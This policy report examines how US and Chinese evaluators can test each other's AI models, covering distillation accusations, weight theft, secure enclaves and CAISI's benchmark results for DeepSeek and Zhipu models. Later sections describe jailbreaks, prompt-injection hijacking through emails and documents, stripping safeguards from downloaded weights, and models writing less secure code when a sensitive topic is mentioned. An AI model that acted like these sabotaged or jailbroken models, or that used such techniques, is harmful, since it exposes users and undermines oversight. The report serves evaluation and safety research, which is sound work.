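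A rival that steals a model's weights gains complete access to the model. A model with 1 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1 terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second, the copy would take about 93 days, but the connection could carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second. A developer can therefore give evaluators a connection that is fast enough for testing but too slow for copying the weights quickly. A slow connection doesn't stop a visitor or employee from carrying the weights out on a storage drive.

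### The September 2026 accusations

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu). According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

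The advisory alleges that the companies bought access from "transfer stations", gray-market resellers that charge a fraction of the official price and make users hard to trace. It also describes how they spread requests over pools of accounts and got around regional restrictions. DeepSeek allegedly prompted models to write out reasoning that their developers try to hide. MiniMax moved its campaign to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop.

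The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, though SecureWorld points out that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. Even if Beijing did not direct the campaigns, a testing partner that trains its own models, as Shanghai AI Laboratory does, would have a use for the outputs it collected. An American company would more easily accept CAICT, whose main work is research and testing.

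China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but said it was willing to hold professional discussions as equals.

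The ministry had responded to an earlier accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 by arguing that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET). If the claim about MiniMax is accurate, this argument is weak, because a company could start collecting data within a day.

The two governments agree that distillation can be legitimate. Kratsios, the US science adviser, said it plays a vital role in making smaller, more efficient models but objected to covert copying on a large scale, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that neither country's law has a clear, usable definition of distillation. An access agreement would therefore need its own definition, along with rules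 on which outputs evaluators may keep, who may see those outputs and when evaluators must delete them.

One of the advisory's recommendations could distort Chinese tests. It advises companies to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, for example by reducing how deeply the model reasons, but says that safety researchers and outside evaluators should know when a company alters their answers. A Chinese institute that reaches an American model through a reseller, however, looks like any other suspicious customer. It might test a deliberately weakened model and report that American AI is less capable than it is. A registered account, with a written promise of unaltered answers, would fix this with little risk to American security.

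### What friendly testers get

The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Under the agreements, the institute would receive access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Domino Theory reported that an executive order in June 2026 added a voluntary process in which developers can submit models to the government for up to 30 days of testing. The evaluation method is not public.

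Trusted government testers can also get model versions with fewer safeguards, as UK AISI and CAISI did for the American models in the Kimi K3 assessment. In 2025, Anthropic let both bodies see the scores its content filters gave their requests, which made weaknesses in the filters easier to find. The developers still decide whom to invite. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's outside testers as "trusted".

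Competing companies have been more cautious with each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models through special interfaces with some safeguards relaxed. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that in 2026 they discussed a binding agreement to do more such testing. Each would have had access only to the other's released models and would have promised not to keep the other's data, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

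OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned a deal to test each other's models after it reached the contract stage, and nobody has publicly explained why. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) offers some possible reasons. A tester learns where a rival's model fails and can train its own model on the rival's answers. A competitor's warning also creates a written record that could be expensive in court if the company releases the model anyway. These reasons are guesses from an article for investors, but they would also apply to a Chinese tester.

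The failed deal suggests a limit on how much access rivals would give each other. The two companies work under the same laws and could have sued each other for breaking the contract, yet they considered only access to released models. A Chinese institute could hardly expect more from either of them. Its promise not to keep data would also be less convincing, because China's National Intelligence Law requires organizations to assist intelligence work.

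China also has little access to offer in exchange. Americans can already download the weights of most leading Chinese models, so they need China's cooperation only to test closed or unreleased ones. The United States would need a reason other than reciprocal access to open its models to Chinese testers, such as the chance that they might find a flaw American testers had missed.

### What Washington did about foreign access in June

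Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department's June licensing order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models applied even to the company's foreign employees. Export lawyers call giving a foreigner access inside the United States a "deemed export".

Anthropic responded to the government's unpublished order by disabling both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The department then allowed release to specific trusted partners. At the end of June, it withdrew the controls entirely after reviewing the risk that the wrong people would obtain the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that exports and deemed exports of the models no longer needed a license, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Bove (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI models are back online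 after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable.

Washington soon let ordinary foreign customers back in, so the episode doesn't show that it opposes all foreign access. But one department could end a joint test on its own. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the June action and that the law didn't require them to.

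A company that agreed to give a Chinese institute access would want written confirmation from the Commerce Department first.

### Sending tests to the model's owner

Evaluators could test a foreign model without access to it by sending their tests to the developer, which would run them and return the results. But the developer would see every task, so it could infer what worries the other government and train later models on the tasks.

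The developer could also cheat on the test. To keep it from training the model on the tasks first, the two sides could require it to publish a hash of the weights before it receives them. But an auditor would need to see the weights to check the hash, and the hash wouldn't show whether the developer had used a poor scaffold or a small token budget to lower the model's score on a hacking test.

The evaluators could ask the developer to run the same set-up on an open-weight model, then repeat the run themselves. If the two scores match, the set-up probably works, though the developer could still have treated its own model differently. This method suits harmless tasks that the evaluators don't mind revealing to the developer.

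### Using a neutral laboratory

Evaluators could give their tests to a laboratory in a third country, which would run them through an interface to the developer's model and return only the results. The developer would still see the tests unless it agreed not to log the requests.

Singapore has experience with joint testing, but its laboratory would need expertise in hacking and weapons to recognize a badly run test. US law would stop American agencies from sharing tests that contain secret information about nuclear weapons design. The laboratory would also be an obvious target for spies from both countries and others. Its staff would be foreign persons under American export rules, so another order like the one in June could cut off their access too.

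An industry body would have some of the necessary skills. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards organization without government oversight by early 2027 at the latest, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Beijing would be unlikely to see a body run by three American companies as neutral, and Washington would have the same doubt about a Chinese equivalent.

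### Hiding the tests from one side and the weights from the other

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It offers a way to run secret tests on a secret model:

1. Both sides inspect the code of a program that will run the tests and report the results.
2. They load the program into the enclave, where the chip encrypts everything in memory.
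3. The chip calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a key that its manufacturer built in.
4. Each side checks that the hash matches the program it inspected. The developer then sends its encrypted weights to the enclave, the evaluators send their encrypted tests, and both supply the keys.
5. The program runs the tests, releases only the results both sides agreed on, and erases everything else.

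The size of the result limits how much information can leak. A pass or fail for each of 500 tasks takes 500 bits. The terabyte of weights in the earlier example contains 8 trillion bits, so someone who hid a fragment of the weights in every result would need 16 billion such tests to extract them all. Pass-or-fail results are also nearly useless for distillation. But they would still disclose the model's capability, so information barriers protect less in AI than they do for warheads.

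Mistakes are harder to find when the enclave releases only short results, because evaluators need transcripts to understand faults like those in the virtual computers used for the network's 2025 hacking tests. If the enclave releases transcripts, however, a rival can use them to train its own model. Another model inside the enclave could read each transcript and release only a label, such as "crashed", "refused" or "tried and failed", but it might misjudge the transcripts, as the network's automated graders often did.

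Both sides also have to trust the hardware. American companies design the most widely used chips with this feature, so Chinese evaluators might suspect a backdoor. American developers would worry more about whoever controlled the building that housed the servers. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract protected keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors.

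Bucknall and colleagues describe the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory and divided control of the flights between the two sides. The country under observation could inspect the plane beforehand or insist on supplying its own, and the members had agreed in advance how sharp the pictures could be. Similarly, an AI developer could supply the computers, the evaluators could inspect them, and both could agree how detailed the results would be. Countries can also leave such arrangements, as the United States did in 2020 and Russia did in 2021.

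Researchers have run small trials of enclave testing. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried it with Anthropic and UK AISI, but used a public model and public questions in place of secret ones. In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. These trials show that the basic steps work, but not that an enclave can run the largest models, which need many connected chips, or withstand an attack by an intelligence agency.

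American and Chinese institutes could run a similar trial with an open-weight model and harmless tasks. Each would try to extract the weights or tests it wasn't supposed to see, first from a machine in the other's building and then from one in its own. If either succeeded, they would have found the weakness before putting secret weights or tests on the system.

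## Testing open-weight Chinese models without an official exchange

Because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai) publish their models' weights, American evaluators already have deeper access to most leading Chinese models than any likely agreement would give them. The Chinese government can learn much less about American AI from published weights.

### What a download makes possible

To test Zhipu's GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. The newer GLM-5.3 would fit in the memory of a single server with eight high-end AI chips. It has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and at one byte each they take up about 320 gigabytes. Zhipu's license lets anyone use and modify the model.

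Zhipu can't see the tasks that CAISI runs on a downloaded copy of its model, so the test stays private. It also can't change the model halfway through or give worse answers to a customer it finds suspicious. Evaluators can train the model further, study what happens inside it as it works, or repeat a test on exactly the same model a year later.

Several organizations can also check each other's findings. After Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). In tests by Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, a record for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks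 in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

These tests can correct a misleading impression. The two House chairs based their comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on an analysis by Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's estimate for the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be around the start of 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. GLM-5.3 may share Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks and still be weaker overall.

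### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its results on May 1. It ran the model on rented cloud chips, using the settings DeepSeek recommended, including the maximum amount of reasoning. It also checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own score on a science test. These steps made it harder for DeepSeek to complain that CAISI had handicapped the model.

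The evaluation covered nine benchmarks in five domains. CAISI classed two of them as held out: its private programming test PortBench and the ARC Prize Foundation's unpublished set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
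| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was roughly eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested a much smaller lag. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old.

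Both sets of scores can be accurate. All three models in the table score at least 90% on mathematics and GPQA-Diamond, so those tests can show little difference between them. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek could not have included PortBench, because CAISI keeps it private.

CAISI gives a margin of error for each model's overall score on its item response theory (IRT) scale, but not for the eight-month estimate. A rough calculation shows that sampling error matters little. The best American score rose from about 800 points with GPT-5 to 1,260 with GPT-5.5 some eight months later, or nearly 60 points a month. V4 Pro's margin of 28 points equals about half a month of progress at that rate. The choice of benchmarks can change the estimate by much more.

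### Objections to the eight-month figure

DeepSeek can't inspect PortBench for mistakes or for tasks that happen to suit American models. American developers may also have an advantage on private tests, because CAISI reaches their models through cloud services, and a company could in principle keep the tasks it receives and train later models on them. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are only "semi-private", meaning a few outside parties may have seen them.

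Public benchmarks have a similar weakness, since any developer can train on them. CAISI's finding also rests partly on public tests. Averaging the scores within each domain and then across the five domains puts V4 Pro 7.7 points behind Opus 4.6. Without the two held-out tests, the gap is 4 points, and most of that comes from the hacking puzzles. Those puzzles are public, so DeepSeek can run them itself. But CAISI tried V4 Pro on only some of them and used its IRT model to estimate the full score, which is weaker evidence than a complete run.

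CAISI also chose to weight the five domains equally, although it tested V4 Pro's cyber skills and abstract reasoning with one benchmark each. Someone who cared only about mathematics and science would rank V4 Pro slightly above Opus 4.6. CAISI chose the benchmarks before seeing the scores, but that didn't make the choice neutral.

UK AISI found V4 Pro comparable on short hacking tasks to Opus 4.5, a model five months older. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network intrusion, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best cyber models even when it was released. These results support a lag of well over two months in cyber, but they don't confirm a lag of eight months.

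CAISI's cost comparison is open to a different objection, because it included only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. V4 Pro looks far cheaper in UK AISI's comparison with Opus 4.5. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

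CAISI's choice is reasonable for a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate American alternative. For example, GPT-5.4 mini matched V4 Pro on the hacking puzzles. The British comparison better shows how cheaply an attacker can now get abilities that were expensive a few months earlier.

A similar disagreement arose in July. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but the model solved only 42% of PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6.

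### Censorship and safeguards

CAISI had used the same approach on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The model narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, but it solved 40% of the Cybench hacking puzzles, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. CAISI also asked it politically sensitive questions in four languages. It agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when it answered in Chinese and 7% when it answered in English, so an evaluator who tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

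Access to the same weights doesn't settle every disagreement. Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that DeepSeek-R1 solved 25% of the Cybench puzzles, while CAISI's table for Kimi K2 Thinking lists 17% for the original R1 and 36% for the version DeepSeek released in May 2025. The two institutes would have to compare settings to explain the difference.

Outside tests of safeguards have produced mixed results. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that stated a malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, or tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building attacks but had no openly malicious purpose. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models did.

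CAISI also tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model read while working as an agent. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI searched automatically for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American models. Zhipu had published no results of its own on hijacking, safeguards or cyber ability, so CAISI's report gave outsiders much information that the developer had not.

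Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), removing GLM-5.3's safeguards, as the House chairs described, costs an estimated $4,400 and cuts the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

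Such comparisons set a downloaded model with no external safeguards against a commercial service with filters. Baptista and Chen reported that Zhipu said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Those systems protect only the copies whose operators keep the systems running, and anyone with the weights can undo the training. Tests of downloaded weights therefore show what a criminal could do with the model, but not how well Zhipu protects its own service. CAISI did not test that service and warned that results there could differ.

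### What Chinese evaluators can see

Chinese organizations test American models too. Concordia AI's risk monitoring includes them and measures both safeguards and dangerous abilities, so it can track how risky the products on sale are. But for closed models, Concordia AI can test only the versions that companies offer the public.

Unlike CAISI, a Chinese institute can't have the filters around American models switched off, and it could not test Mythos Preview at all while Anthropic limited access to trusted partners. Officials in Beijing badly want to know what Mythos can do. According to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, they worry that it could exploit flaws in Chinese software and that Washington might use it against China.

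Much of what Beijing can learn about Mythos Preview therefore comes from American and British publications. CAISI reported that the model scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. Chinese evaluators can at least check GLM-5.2's score, since the model and the benchmark are both public. A similar result would give them some reason to trust the score for Mythos Preview. They would need CAISI's exact settings, though, because CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 later that month reported 24% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark.

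They can also download American open-weight models, but other American models worry them more. In CAISI's 2025 results, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss solved 49.5% of Cybench, 24 percentage points less than GPT-5. In the ranking that the House chairs cited in November 2026, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

### What a downloaded model cannot show

Foreign governments usually get the weights at the same time as everyone else. Zhipu gave selected security partners two weeks to test GLM-5.3 before it released the weights. An American evaluator who found a serious danger after the release could warn potential victims, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded. The evaluator could have warned Zhipu in time only through an exchange before release.

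Evaluators also learn little from downloaded models about the ones a developer keeps to itself. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu all have closed models as well as open ones, and may have stronger models that they haven't announced. CAISI's eight-month gap is between released models, so the gap between the best models inside each country's laboratories could be larger or smaller.

Evaluators who have a model's weights can sometimes show that it has memorized a text, but they can't reconstruct all of its training data. This makes it hard to tell whether a high score comes from skill or from exposure to the test, or whether the developer distilled another company's model.

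CAISI could also measure how readily GLM-5.2 complies with requests to build attacks and still not know whether Zhipu had run the same tests internally or deliberately accepted the result. Developers sometimes explain such decisions publicly, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3 when it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools for cyber defense. But officials would have to ask Zhipu which internal result would have stopped the release.

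Many people use these models only in modified form. The American company Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on one of Moonshot's, and Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party point out that companies can adapt and rename a model without disclosing its origin. Further training may weaken safeguards or change behavior, so test results for Moonshot's original model don't necessarily apply to Cursor's.

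The committees' chairs are also concerned about behavior that appears only under particular conditions. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned a politically sensitive topic. An ordinary programming test contains few such requests. In a hypothetical case, a model writes insecure code for 20% of normal requests and 30% of requests that mention a banned group. If one test request in 1,000 mentions the group, the overall rate rises only from 20% to 20.01%.

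An evaluator who suspected the problem could request the same programs with and without the mention. About 300 requests of each type would usually be enough to detect the difference. Choosing which topics to try is harder, because there are countless possibilities. Downloaded weights help, because evaluators can run huge numbers of variations without the developer noticing. An official exchange would help less, because a developer would not admit to planting such behavior and might not know about it if it had caused it by accident.

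Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs nevertheless recommended that the government evaluate Chinese models systematically. Regular testing would make it easier to notice when a new version behaves differently from the last.

### How much outside testing can replace

Independent testing can replace some layers of an exchange much better than others.

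| Layer | Americans testing Chinese models | Chinese evaluators testing American models |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories and terms | Replaces nothing | Replaces nothing |
| Statistical and reporting method | Replaces almost nothing | Replaces almost nothing |
| Elicitation practice | Replaces part, through experience with each model | Replaces less, because safeguards and usage limits interfere |
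| Aggregate results | Replaces most, for released open-weight models | Replaces part, for public versions only |
| Model access | Replaces nearly all, for released open-weight models | Replaces little, except for weaker open-weight models |

American evaluators who run a Chinese model learn how it behaves and which prompts and settings suit it, though its developer may know better ones. Running the model doesn't show them what a Chinese regulator means by "loss of control" or how a Chinese institute calculates its margins of error. They can learn some of this from published standards and could learn more from conversations.

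Washington therefore has little reason to give up anything valuable in return for scores or access limited to released open-weight models. Beijing would gain more from an exchange of results, and American officials have more to lose from one, because China can't measure the strongest American models itself.

### If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights

This advantage depends on decisions made in China. The Straits Times reported that in the summer of 2026, the commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and other companies about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. The officials considered limits on both closed and more open models, though these might apply only to future ones. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed letting developers release basic open-source tools after a simple filing, while barring the most sensitive frontier models from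 public release or restricting them to domestic use. Beijing has not announced such a rule, and its draft export-control list from October exempts technology already public through open-source release.

American evaluators would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but those models would soon be out of date. To test new models, they would have to use the developer's online service or a copy hosted by another company, as UK AISI and CAISI did when they assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights. If a model were available only through the developer's own servers, CAISI could not use PortBench without revealing the tasks to the developer.

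If the Chinese government cut off foreign access to the online services too, the US government would have to rely on intelligence and developers' claims. If it had seen only DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro, it might have thought the gap between American and Chinese models was much smaller than it was.

A partial ban on open-weight releases could lead Americans to underestimate Chinese AI. If Chinese companies released their second-best models and withheld their best, China's measured lag would grow even if its AI was advancing as fast as before. The two governments would then have more reason to discuss sharing test results and model access, because the United States could no longer download China's best models.
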